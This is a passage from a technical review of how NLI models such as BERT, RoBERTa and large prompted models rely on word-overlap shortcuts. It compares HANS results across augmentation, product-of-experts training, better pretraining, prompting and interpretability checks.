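The last feature costs more than one bit per label, probably because classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfit and make confident mistakes.

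The two features give four kinds of sequence, each with a counterpart in NLI.

| Kind | Contains a 2 | Has the strong feature | Label | NLI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes | 1 | Entailed, complete overlap |
| Neither | No | No | 0 | Not entailed, incomplete overlap |
| Weak-only | Yes | No | 0 | Not entailed, complete overlap |
| Strong-only | No | Yes | 1 | Entailed, incomplete overlap |

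Training started from 200,000 sequences, half "both" and half "neither", so the number 2 alone was enough to predict every label. Jha and colleagues then added 0 to 100,000 each of weak-only and strong-only counterexamples. Ten amounts of each, four strong features and three runs per setting would have produced 1,200 models, but a few jobs failed, leaving 1,191. Each model was a small recurrent network with no pretraining. The test sequences used new numbers, so a network could not pass by memorizing which numbers had appeared together.

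### What the counterexamples changed

Jha and colleagues expected weak-only counterexamples to make a model stop using the weak feature without making it use the strong one. A regression across all the models supported this. More weak-only examples were associated with higher accuracy on weak-only sequences (a coefficient of 0.37) but had no clear effect on strong-only sequences (0.03, p = 0.25).

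Whether networks learned the right rule depended heavily on how difficult the strong feature was. When the strong feature was the presence of a 1, they learned the rule even with 10,000 "both" sequences for every weak-only one. When it was an adjacent duplicate, equal numbers of "both" and weak-only sequences were not enough. The networks stopped treating a 2 as a sign of label 1, but in most settings they did not use the duplicate consistently. They used it consistently only when the training data also contained many strong-only sequences.

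### How one weak rule can replace another

Accuracy on all four kinds of sequence helps show which rule a network follows. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five possible rules when the strong feature is an adjacent duplicate.

| Rule | Both | Neither | Weak-only | Strong-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 if there is a 2, otherwise 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answer 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
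| Always answer 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Answer 1 only if there is a 2 and a duplicate | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Answer 1 if there is a duplicate, otherwise 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Before any counterexamples were added, the networks behaved as if they followed the first rule. Adding up to about 2,000 strong-only sequences, 1% of the training data, raised accuracy on strong-only sequences, but accuracy on "neither" and weak-only sequences stayed flat or fell. The networks were moving towards always answering 1. They had stopped treating the absence of a 2 as a sign of 0, but showed no sign of using the duplicate more. Testing only on strong-only sequences would have made this look like progress. With more counterexamples, accuracy on all four types of sequence rose together.

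The arithmetic shows why the joint rise matters. If a network ignores duplicates and answers 1 to a fraction a of the sequences with a 2 and a fraction b of those without, its accuracies are

both = a, weak-only = 1 − a, strong-only = b, neither = 1 − b.

Any gain on strong-only sequences then comes with an equal loss on "neither" sequences, and the same is true of the other two kinds. A network can improve on both members of a pair only by using something besides the 2.

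The shift at 1% must involve more than a change from one rule about the 2 to another. With 2,000 strong-only sequences, 100,000 of the 102,000 training sequences without a 2 still had label 0, so always answering 1 would fit them badly. Jha and colleagues suspect that near this level networks rely on other features, such as particular pairs of numbers, that work in training but fail on the new numbers in the test.

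Weak-only counterexamples produced a similar two-stage pattern, with more variation. For the two hardest features, accuracy on strong-only sequences never became high, although the other three accuracies reached 100%. That matches the fourth rule, which requires both a 2 and a duplicate. The training data partly explain this result, because without strong-only sequences the fourth and fifth rules fit the data equally well, however many weak-only sequences are added. Accordingly, when there were only 0 or 10 strong-only sequences with adjacent duplicates, adding weak-only ones did not improve strong-only accuracy.

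### Inversion as a weak-only treatment

Inverted sentences are weak-only examples because they combine word overlap with the label "non-entailment". The two larger sets that Min and colleagues used made up only 0.1% to 0.4% of the training data, well within the range where the toy networks tended to switch to another weak rule.

But the 1% level may not carry over to MNLI. Jha and colleagues could not tell whether the share of counterexamples or their absolute number mattered, and the ratio of supporting to contradicting examples may also matter. The toy task had 100,000 "both" sequences and 2,000 weak-only sequences, a ratio of 50:1. MNLI starts at about 8:1 because so few of its pairs have complete overlap, and 1,215 inversions lower the ratio to 1.5:1, so inversion is a strong treatment by that measure.

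MNLI also has plenty of strong-only examples. About a third of its pairs, some 130,000, are entailed, and only 2,158 of those have complete overlap. A model that answered "entailment" only when overlap was complete would do badly in training, so training pushes BERT to learn other signs of entailment, which the toy networks' training often did not do.

A model that used only word overlap would accept entailed and non-entailed HANS pairs equally often, because in both kinds every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. After augmentation with inversion examples, BERT accepted 77% of the entailed lexical overlap pairs and 27% of the non-entailed ones, so it must be using something besides overlap. That could still be a surface cue such as noun order.

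### What pretraining changes

The main reply to the toy results is that BERT learned a good deal about English before it saw any NLI examples. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested how much this matters. They hypothesized that a model needs less evidence against a weak feature when pretraining has made the strong one comparatively easy to extract. Their measure is

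relative extractability = bits for the weak feature / bits for the strong feature,

so a higher value means that the strong feature is easier to extract compared with the weak one.

The researchers fine-tuned several models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one task, the strong feature was agreement between subject and verb, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". The weak feature was a singular noun just before the verb, here "lawyer". Initially, every grammatical training sentence had both features. The researchers then varied the share of sentences with only the weak feature, such as the same sentence with "wounds" instead of "wound", from 0% to 50% of the 2,000 training examples. For each of 20 pairs of features, they found the lowest share at which the model performed almost perfectly.

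That share fell as relative extractability rose, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained model. When the strong feature was easier to extract than the weak one, models often used it even with no counterexamples in training. The correlations fit the hypothesis well, but Lovering and colleagues note that they don't establish cause.

BERT can contain the syntax relevant to HANS and still rely on word overlap, which may be far easier to extract. Lovering and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered who did what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy, but they did not compare how easily syntax and word overlap can be extracted for NLI. If the doer of an action is harder to extract from passives than from active sentences, that could explain why BERT needs more examples of passives.

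In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained RoBERTa models on amounts of text ranging from 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which had seen about 30 billion. Each of their 20 tasks paired a linguistic feature with a surface feature. In one task, a training sentence had label 1 if its main verb ended in "-ing", and every such sentence also contained "the". They then replaced 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones in which only the linguistic feature predicted the label.

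| Words of pretraining | Share of replaced sentences at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not reached at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly winning at 0% |

Most of the models with little pretraining could detect the linguistic features in control tasks with no competing cue, but they still preferred the surface features. During pretraining, a model therefore seems to learn to represent a feature first and to favour it only much later. The Missed Connection Hypothesis describes this gap.

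BERT's 3.3 billion words of pretraining fall between the last two rows, so 0.1% of inverted sentences could plausibly be enough to change which feature it uses. But the comparison is loose, because word overlap was not among the surface features and the models' resistance varied by feature. RoBERTa-base, for example, relied little on sentence length but heavily on capitalization. Warstadt and colleagues also expect NLI to need more data, because entailment depends on syntax, word meaning and world knowledge together.

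More pretraining also doesn't guarantee that a model will prefer entailment to overlap. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) prompted GPT-3 with MNLI examples that fitted both rules. The base model tended to follow shallow features such as overlap, while an instruction-tuned version tended to follow entailment, perhaps because its instruction tuning had included similar tasks.

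### Checks that use the model's answers

Pretraining makes it plausible but not certain that a treated model really uses syntax, so each one needs testing. The table lists five checks, each with a shortcut it can expose.

| Check | Shortcut it can expose |
|---|---|
| Entailed counterparts of each trained construction | Rejecting every sentence of that type |
| Matched pairs with the same words and different labels | Relying on noun order or a marker such as "by" |
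| New vocabulary and new templates | Remembering words or sentence patterns |
| Entailed pairs with little word overlap | Requiring overlap before answering "entailment" |
| Swaps of internal representations | Reaching the right answer by an unintended route |

Entailed counterparts are useful in both training and testing. For inversion, the counterpart is a pair that reverses the nouns but keeps the meaning, such as a passive premise with an active hypothesis. Testing on these pairs shows whether a model rejects every reversal, and training on them removes the reward for doing so. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, trained without such counterparts, gave every passive the one label it had seen on passives.

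Matched pairs hold the words nearly constant so that each candidate rule predicts a different set of answers.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | "Overlap means yes" | "Reversed nouns mean no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge paid the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | No | Yes | No |
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The judge paid the actor. | No | Yes | Yes |

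Each shortcut gets one of the three right. If a set counts as correct only when all three answers are right, both shortcuts score zero, and the pattern of errors suggests which shortcut the model uses. BERT's errors on passives after inversion tend to match the last column.

New vocabulary alone is a fairly weak check, so Warstadt and colleagues changed the sentence templates too. They trained models to distinguish the main verb from a verb in one kind of subordinate clause and tested them on another kind. They also included sentences from the new templates in which the linguistic and surface features agreed. If a model fails on those as well, the unfamiliar template is probably the problem, and the result is little evidence of which feature the model relies on. HANS already differs from the inverted MNLI sentences in vocabulary and structure, so inversion passes part of this check.

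HANS cannot be used for the fourth check because all its pairs have complete overlap. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) trained BERT on MNLI and sorted SNLI pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise.

| Word overlap | Entailed pairs (%) | Non-entailed pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7 | 13.3 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 |
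| Above 0 and under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 |

Models are strongly biased towards "entailment" only when word overlap is complete, and low overlap biases them towards "non-entailment". Three training methods that raised accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs barely changed the low-overlap bias. Some errors on low-overlap entailed pairs may reflect difficulty rather than bias, since these pairs require knowledge of synonyms and broader terms. It is therefore more useful to compare accuracy on them before and after treatment. If accuracy falls after inversion, the model has become more likely to answer "non-entailment" even on pairs very different from those the treatment needed to correct.

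### Looking inside the model

A model can pass all four of these checks and still compute its answers in an unintended way. To look inside the model, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the model's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that training methods that improved accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs also made word overlap easier for a probe to extract. A better score is therefore not evidence that the overlap cue is gone from the model.

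The 2020 study of negation by Geiger and colleagues shows how to test for use. Its pairs differ in one word, and a short procedure solves them all:

1. Determine whether the premise's word is narrower or broader than the hypothesis's word.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse that relation.
3. Answer "entailment" if the result is "narrower", and "neutral" otherwise.

The question is whether BERT, after fine-tuning on negated pairs, stores the relation from the first step and uses it. Probes could recover the relation at 34 of the 36 places the researchers examined, so the probes could not show which place mattered.

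The study's interchange interventions address this by swapping internal numbers between examples. Suppose BERT is given the premise "They are not near trees" and the hypothesis "They are not near elms". "Trees" is broader than "elms", and "not" reverses the relation, so the answer is "entailment". The intervention replaces the numbers at one place in BERT with those from a pair with the narrower word in the premise and the broader one in the hypothesis, such as "pugs" and "dogs". If that place stores the relation between the words, BERT should now answer "neutral". Numbers from another broader-to-narrower pair should not change the answer.

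Testing every pair of examples at all 36 places would have taken almost 300 million swaps. After a partial search, Geiger and colleagues chose the hypothesis's changed word in the third of BERT's twelve layers and ran all 7 million swaps there. They then drew a graph with one point per example, linked two points if swaps between them behaved as predicted, and looked for groups in which every point was linked to every other. Swaps between examples with the same relation would all behave as predicted even at a place that has no effect on BERT's output, so each group also had to include swaps that changed the answer.

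Besides the group of 98 examples, the search found separate groups of 63, 47 and 37. Together they cover 245 of the 2,678 examples, or 9%. If each link were an independent coin flip, the expected number of groups of size k among n examples would be

C(n, k) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples from n. For k = 21 this is about 10⁻¹¹. Links that share an example are unlikely to be independent, so the figure overstates the certainty, but chance is still a poor explanation. The largest group uses only 13 of the dataset's 69 narrower words, which suggests that BERT handles some areas of meaning in a common way.

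Failed swaps are weaker evidence, because a model can spread one piece of information over several numbers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that correctly computes "p and q". Its two internal numbers are mixtures of the inputs:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q.

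The model answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. If h₁ stored p, then for the input p = 0, q = 1, replacing h₁ with its value when both inputs are 1 should change the answer to "true". But the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) by 20° separates p from q, and such replacements then give the expected answers.

The researchers used training to find a rotation for a language model that had learned the negation task perfectly, and every swap then had the predicted effect. But closer analysis showed that the model had stored the identities of the two words at that point, rather than the relation between them ("broader" or "narrower") as a separate fact. Even a perfect result can therefore fit more than one account of what a model stores. Another weakness is that a swap with no effect can match the prediction by default, so *Causal Abstractions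 of Neural Networks* (2021) concentrates on swaps that change the model's answer.

Applied to HANS, the method could test whether BERT records who performed an action. The test would use the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The judge paid the actor", for which the correct answer is "no". It would replace the numbers for the premise's two nouns with those from "The actor was paid by the judge" and then, separately, with those from "The judge paid the actor". The judge is the payer in both of these sentences but comes last in one and first in the other. If both replacements change the answer to "yes", BERT is probably using the judge's role. If only one does, BERT may be using word order or the form of the sentence. The two nouns are the same in every sentence, so their identities alone could not produce the change.

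## Choosing between added examples, other training methods and larger models

A researcher whose model relies on word overlap can add training examples, keep the same data but change how the model trains on it, or switch to a model with better pretraining. HANS scores exist for all three approaches, which allows a rough comparison.

### Methods that change the training

Product of experts pairs the main model with a second, deliberately biased one. The biased model is given only the features that a shortcut would use, such as how many of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. The more confidently it predicts an example's label, the less that example counts in training the main model. Entailed pairs with complete overlap therefore have little effect on the main model, which makes it less likely to learn the heuristic. Learned mixing and DRiFt are variants of the same idea. DRiFt fits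 the main model to whatever the biased model leaves unexplained.

Another method gives extra weight to examples that a simple recurrent network learns and then forgets during training. It doesn't require a description of the shortcut, because the network is likely to forget pairs that contradict the shortcut.

Min and colleagues listed published HANS scores for these methods alongside their own. Cells with three numbers show results for lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent pairs, in that order. Accuracies are percentages, and the d' values are calculated from them.

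| Treatment of BERT | Overall | Entailed | Non-entailed | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 96 / 99 / 99 | 28 / 5 / 13 | 1.2 / 0.7 / 1.2 |
| 1,215 inversions | 62 | 77 / 85 / 97 | 73 / 23 / 18 | 1.4 / 0.3 / 1.0 |
| 405 inversions and passives | 65 | 92 / 96 / 98 | 64 / 13 / 26 | 1.8 / 0.6 / 1.4 |
| DRiFt | 66 | 77 / 71 / 76 | 71 / 41 / 61 | 1.3 / 0.3 / 1.0 |
| Product of experts | 67 | 94 / 96 / 98 | 62 / 19 / 30 | 1.9 / 0.9 / 1.5 |
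| Learned mixing | 69 | 68 / 84 / 81 | 77 / 45 / 60 | 1.2 / 0.9 / 1.1 |
| Extra weight on forgotten examples | 74 | 77 / 91 / 93 | 82 / 41 / 61 | 1.7 / 1.1 / 1.8 |

All four methods that change the training have higher overall accuracy than augmentation, but the ranking by d' is different. Learned mixing gains 12 points overall, but its d' is close to untreated BERT's, so most of the gain comes from answering "entailment" less often. Its 69% accuracy is about what untreated BERT might reach with a better threshold alone. DRiFt has the same weakness, and its d' on subsequence pairs is lower than untreated BERT's.

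Product of experts and the mixed augmentation set both make BERT better at telling entailed from non-entailed pairs in the lexical overlap and constituent categories, and both keep accuracy on entailed pairs above 90%. The two-point difference between their overall scores could easily be due to chance. Weighting forgotten examples gives the best overall score and the highest d' on subsequence and constituent pairs, but it lowers accuracy on entailed lexical overlap pairs by 19 points.

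Changing the training method tends to help most on the cases where inversion helped least. With extra weight on forgotten examples, BERT correctly classified 61% of the non-entailed constituent pairs, compared with 18% after inversion. This is probably because reweighting affects every kind of example in MNLI, while inversion adds only one construction. But MNLI has only 14 pairs like the non-entailed subsequence pairs in HANS, so the gain on those HANS pairs probably comes from other examples or from a greater tendency to predict "non-entailment".

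Min and colleagues also list HUBERT+, a model designed to be more sensitive to syntax. It scored 96% on entailed and 70% on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, a better balance than any treatment in the table. But it scored 4% on non-entailed subsequence pairs and 11% on non-entailed constituent pairs, no better than ordinary BERT.

The scores come from separate experiments, and BERT's results vary a good deal between runs, so small differences mean little. Min and colleagues say the other methods are not directly comparable with theirs. They wanted to measure the effect of the training data, so they did not change the model or the training procedure.

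### Finding the shortcut automatically

Product of experts works only if someone can say what the biased model should look at. *UNMASK* automates that step:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of MNLI pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any pair.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns whose link to a label holds up in a second portion of the data.
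3. GPT-4o edits sentences to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label. The pattern counts as a shortcut only if the edit lowers the classifier's probability for the label linked to the pattern.
4. The confirmed patterns become the input to the biased model.

The search produced ten patterns, three of them forms of word overlap. BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither model seemed to use the pattern with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, though it raised the odds of "contradiction" tenfold. That result comes from only 27 edited pairs, but it illustrates why the third step is necessary, since a model may not use a pattern even when it is strong in the data.

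The next table gives average accuracy in percent over three runs. Group weighting, in the third and seventh rows, also balances how often each pattern occurs with each label.

| Model | Training | HANS overall | Lexical overlap, non-entailed | Subsequence, non-entailed | Constituent, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 52.4 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| BERT | Product of experts | 63.8 | 54 | 15 | 29 |
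| BERT | Product of experts, group weighting | 65.0 | 55 | 19 | 35 |
| BERT | Extra weight on errors | 58.2 | 34 | 26 | 34 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 74.5 | 81 | 30 | 41 |
| RoBERTa | Product of experts | 78.0 | 88 | 36 | 52 |
| RoBERTa | Product of experts, group weighting | 78.6 | 90 | 40 | 55 |
| RoBERTa | Extra weight on errors | 72.5 | 74 | 37 | 40 |

Product of experts raised BERT's overall score by 11 points when the bias was discovered automatically, and by 10 in the earlier version, whose designers specified the bias in advance. Automatic discovery therefore seems to lose little, and a full search costs about $10 in language model fees. MNLI accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of ordinary training.

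The loss of accuracy on entailed pairs is less clear. *UNMASK* reports accuracy above 97% on these pairs for nearly every method, but the overall and non-entailed scores together imply that BERT's accuracy on them fell from about 99% to 93% with group weighting. The improvement on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 19 points.

A simple method, similar to weighting forgotten examples, gives extra weight to the examples misclassified in a first training run. It helped BERT but lowered RoBERTa's overall score by two points. *UNMASK* suggests that a stronger model's errors are harder cases, and that training on them more heavily can hurt performance. A more drastic method, removing the shortcut features from the model's internal representations, lowered BERT's MNLI score by about 15 points.

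### What better pretraining does

Untreated RoBERTa scored higher on HANS than any treated version of BERT in the same study. The two models have similar designs, but RoBERTa was pretrained on about nine times as much text. Anyone who can change models should therefore try that first.

Better pretraining doesn't remove the need to train against the heuristics, though. RoBERTa's advantage is greatest on lexical overlap pairs, and it still labeled 70% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs as entailment. Product of experts with group weighting added another four points overall, mostly from non-entailed pairs.

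A larger model doesn't guarantee a good HANS score either. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) trained several language models on 32 SNLI examples and tested them on other datasets, with 50% as the chance score. The OLMo 2 models, with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, scored between 50% and 53% on HANS. But they scored only 53% to 68% on SNLI, so they had barely learned the task, and their HANS scores are poor evidence that they use the heuristics. OPT-13B, which scored 83% on SNLI and 57% on HANS, is a better test because it had learned the task.

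### Testing a model through its prompt

A large language model can attempt HANS without any training on NLI. The researcher describes the task in a prompt and may add a few solved examples, which replace fine-tuning but leave the model's weights unchanged. If those examples come from MNLI, HANS still tests the model on unfamiliar constructions, as it did for BERT. Taking them from HANS itself makes the procedure closer to inoculation.

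Examples matter most for base models, which have had no training in following instructions. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), a model with 530 billion weights scored 51.6% on HANS with no examples, then 60.0% and 73.2% as the number of examples increased. The far smaller GPT-2 stayed near 50%. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with base versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral on HANS and other NLI tests, using examples from each test's own data. Accuracy was poor with no examples, improved greatly with one, and rose little after three or four.

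One sentence pair can hardly teach a model English syntax, so the first example probably shows the model what kind of answer the task requires. A base model's low score without examples is therefore weak evidence that it relies on word overlap.

HANS has been public since 2019, so a prompted model may also have been pretrained on web text that includes its sentences and labels. Madaan and colleagues searched their own pretraining data for runs of eight tokens (words or word pieces) shared with the test and found almost none from HANS. Their result doesn't apply to models trained on other data, and the search would miss a description of the HANS constructions in different words. Writing new templates with new vocabulary is a safer check, and it takes little work because the templates supply the labels.

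### Prompting or fine-tuning

Earlier studies suggested that prompting makes models more robust than fine-tuning does, but they often compared a very large prompted model with a much smaller fine-tuned one. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on models of the same size. They used seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion weights, and gave each one 16 ordinary NLI examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They drew ten samples of examples and tested every model on the lexical overlap part of HANS.

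| Model size | Advantage of fine-tuning, examples from RTE (points) | Advantage of fine-tuning, examples from MNLI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

With RTE, a smaller NLI dataset, fine-tuning did clearly better than putting examples in the prompt for mid-sized models, and the two methods were about equal for the largest model. With MNLI examples in the prompt, only the 30-billion-parameter model did well on HANS, and only in four of its ten runs.

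Fine-tuning on 16 examples, unlike fine-tuning on all of MNLI, does little to teach a model the heuristic, because pairs with complete overlap are so rare in MNLI that a sample of 16 usually contains none. However, the larger models' HANS accuracy kept improving with up to 128 examples. With more data, the smallest models improved on the original task but not on HANS.

Mosbach and colleagues also found that accuracy on HANS depends on when training stops. Only the largest models did well on HANS when they chose the version of each model with the best accuracy on the original task, but smaller models often did well too when they chose by HANS accuracy. For a 13-billion-weight model, 50 random HANS pairs were enough to pick out the good versions. Someone with only a few dozen challenge examples might therefore do better to use them for choosing a stopping point than for training.

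### Where large models still fail

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested the prompted models on HANS questions with no examples, with three random MNLI examples, or with the models writing out their reasoning before answering. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on entailed pairs, then on non-entailed pairs.

| Model | Prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
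|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No examples | 97 / 100 | 96 / 74 | 97 / 80 |
| GPT-4 | Three examples | 97 / 99 | 91 / 71 | 94 / 92 |
| GPT-4 | Reasoning, no examples | 94 / 100 | 98 / 61 | 96 / 94 |
| GPT-3.5 | No examples | 70 / 84 | 59 / 58 | 68 / 40 |
| GPT-3.5 | Three examples | 93 / 39 | 91 / 23 | 97 / 9 |
| Llama 2 70B | No examples | 67 / 41 | 62 / 54 | 78 / 35 |
| Llama 2 70B | Three examples | 100 / 4 | 100 / 3 | 100 / 2 |

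GPT-4 got almost all of the lexical overlap pairs right, including the swaps and passives that BERT got wrong. Its remaining errors were mostly on non-entailed subsequence pairs. Its overall score was about 90% with every prompt, but the prompt affected where the errors fell. Writing out its reasoning made GPT-4 better at rejecting false conclusions in the constituent group and worse at it in the subsequence group.

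Adding three random MNLI examples to the prompt made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 much more likely to answer "entailment". Three examples contain too little evidence about word overlap to teach a heuristic, so they probably lowered the models' threshold for that answer. Anyone who adds examples to a prompt should check accuracy on each label separately, with and without the examples.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts unless they reason step by step. Their Llama 2 results only partly support this. Without examples, the 13-billion-parameter model got 6% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs right, compared with 46% for the 7-billion model and 54% for the 70-billion model.

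Larger models can make mistakes that look much like BERT's. For example, Google's Gemini-Pro answered that "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" entails "The professor recommended the bankers". In its written reasoning, it treated the two sentences as having the same syntax.

All these models, and the later GPT-4o, are now well behind the best available, so their scores are a poor guide to how often a current model fails on HANS. The scores do suggest looking first at sentences in which a noun next to the verb is not its subject, and at clauses whose truth depends on a word such as "if", "unless" or "said".

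Word overlap still affected newer models in tests other than HANS. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models, among others, on inferences from metaphorical sentences. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 92% on the original pairs and 86% after another model rewrote the metaphors literally. If metaphor were the main difficulty, the literal versions should have been easier. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length affect accuracy more than metaphor does, though faulty rewrites could account for some of the drop. *MERGE* (2025) reports that both fine-tuned NLI models and large language models generalize poorly when small replacements create new pairs from familiar ones.

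The problem also affects systems that compare sentences by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent them. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider et al., 2026) tested whether a sentence's embedding was closer to that of a paraphrase or to that of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. Models trained specifically to produce embeddings did almost perfectly when the misleading sentence named a different entity, but struggled when it changed only an attribute or a relation, for example by swapping the subject and object. A model's embeddings can have this weakness even if its answers to direct questions don't, so a good HANS score doesn't show that a search system built on the same model is reliable.

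### Giving the model the meaning directly

Models may fail because they overlook sentence structure. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min and colleagues tried supplying that structure through Abstract Meaning Representation, a type of graph that records who does what to whom. They used an automatic parser to make a graph for every sentence in MNLI and HANS, then fine-tuned BERT on the text, the graphs or both. The BERT scores below are averages of ten runs.

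| Model | Input | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | Text | 84 | 52 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Text and graph written out as text | 83 | 47 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Text and graph processed by a separate network | 84 | 49 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Graph only | 74 | 51 |
| Prompted GPT-4o | Text | 91 | 82 |
| Prompted GPT-4o | Text and graph | 75 | 87 |
| Prompted GPT-4o | Graph only | 68 | 70 |

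With graphs alone, BERT relied more on overlap, labeling 98.3% of HANS pairs "entailment", compared with 94.7% for text alone. A model can apply the overlap heuristic to a graph's concepts and ignore how they are connected. The graphs for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", for example, contain the same concepts and differ only in their connections. Combining graphs with text instead biased BERT strongly toward "non-entailment", even for pairs that were entailed.

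GPT-4o gained five points on HANS from the graphs but lost 16 on MNLI. Min and colleagues found that the graphs exaggerate small differences in wording, which leads the model to reject more hypotheses. This helps on the non-entailed half of HANS and hurts elsewhere. The result for BERT also fits the idea that the model lacks training evidence that structure affects entailment, although parser errors could have contributed.

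### Matching the remedy to the situation

The choice depends largely on whether the shortcut is known and whether the weights are accessible.

| Situation | What to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Any model will do | A model with better pretraining | Errors may remain on harder constructions |
| Known shortcut, and a program can write correctly labelled counterexamples | Augmentation with both labels | Gains may not reach other constructions |
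| Known shortcut, but counterexamples are hard to write | Product of experts | The biased model needs a precise description of the shortcut |
| Unknown shortcut | An automated search like *UNMASK*, or extra weight on forgotten examples | The search finds only patterns that a short program can detect, and reweighting may reduce accuracy on entailed pairs |
| No access to the weights | A stronger model, or different instructions and examples in the prompt | Examples may push answers towards one label |

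The choice also depends on how many errors on entailed pairs are tolerable. A program that checks whether a document supports a claim may do more harm by approving an unsupported claim than by sending a supported one to a person for review. Learned mixing, or even inversion alone, could be acceptable for such a program. An untreated model with a higher threshold for "entailment" might do just as well and is worth trying before any retraining. Where both kinds of error matter equally, product of experts and augmentation with both labels are safer, because they kept accuracy on entailed pairs above 90% in all three HANS groups.

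Inoculation and augmentation are better suited to a researcher who wants to know why a model fails. Both keep the same pretrained model and add a known set of examples, which makes the cause of any improvement much easier to identify. Switching to RoBERTa changes the pretraining, and product of experts changes what the model learns from every example, so an improvement from either could have several causes.
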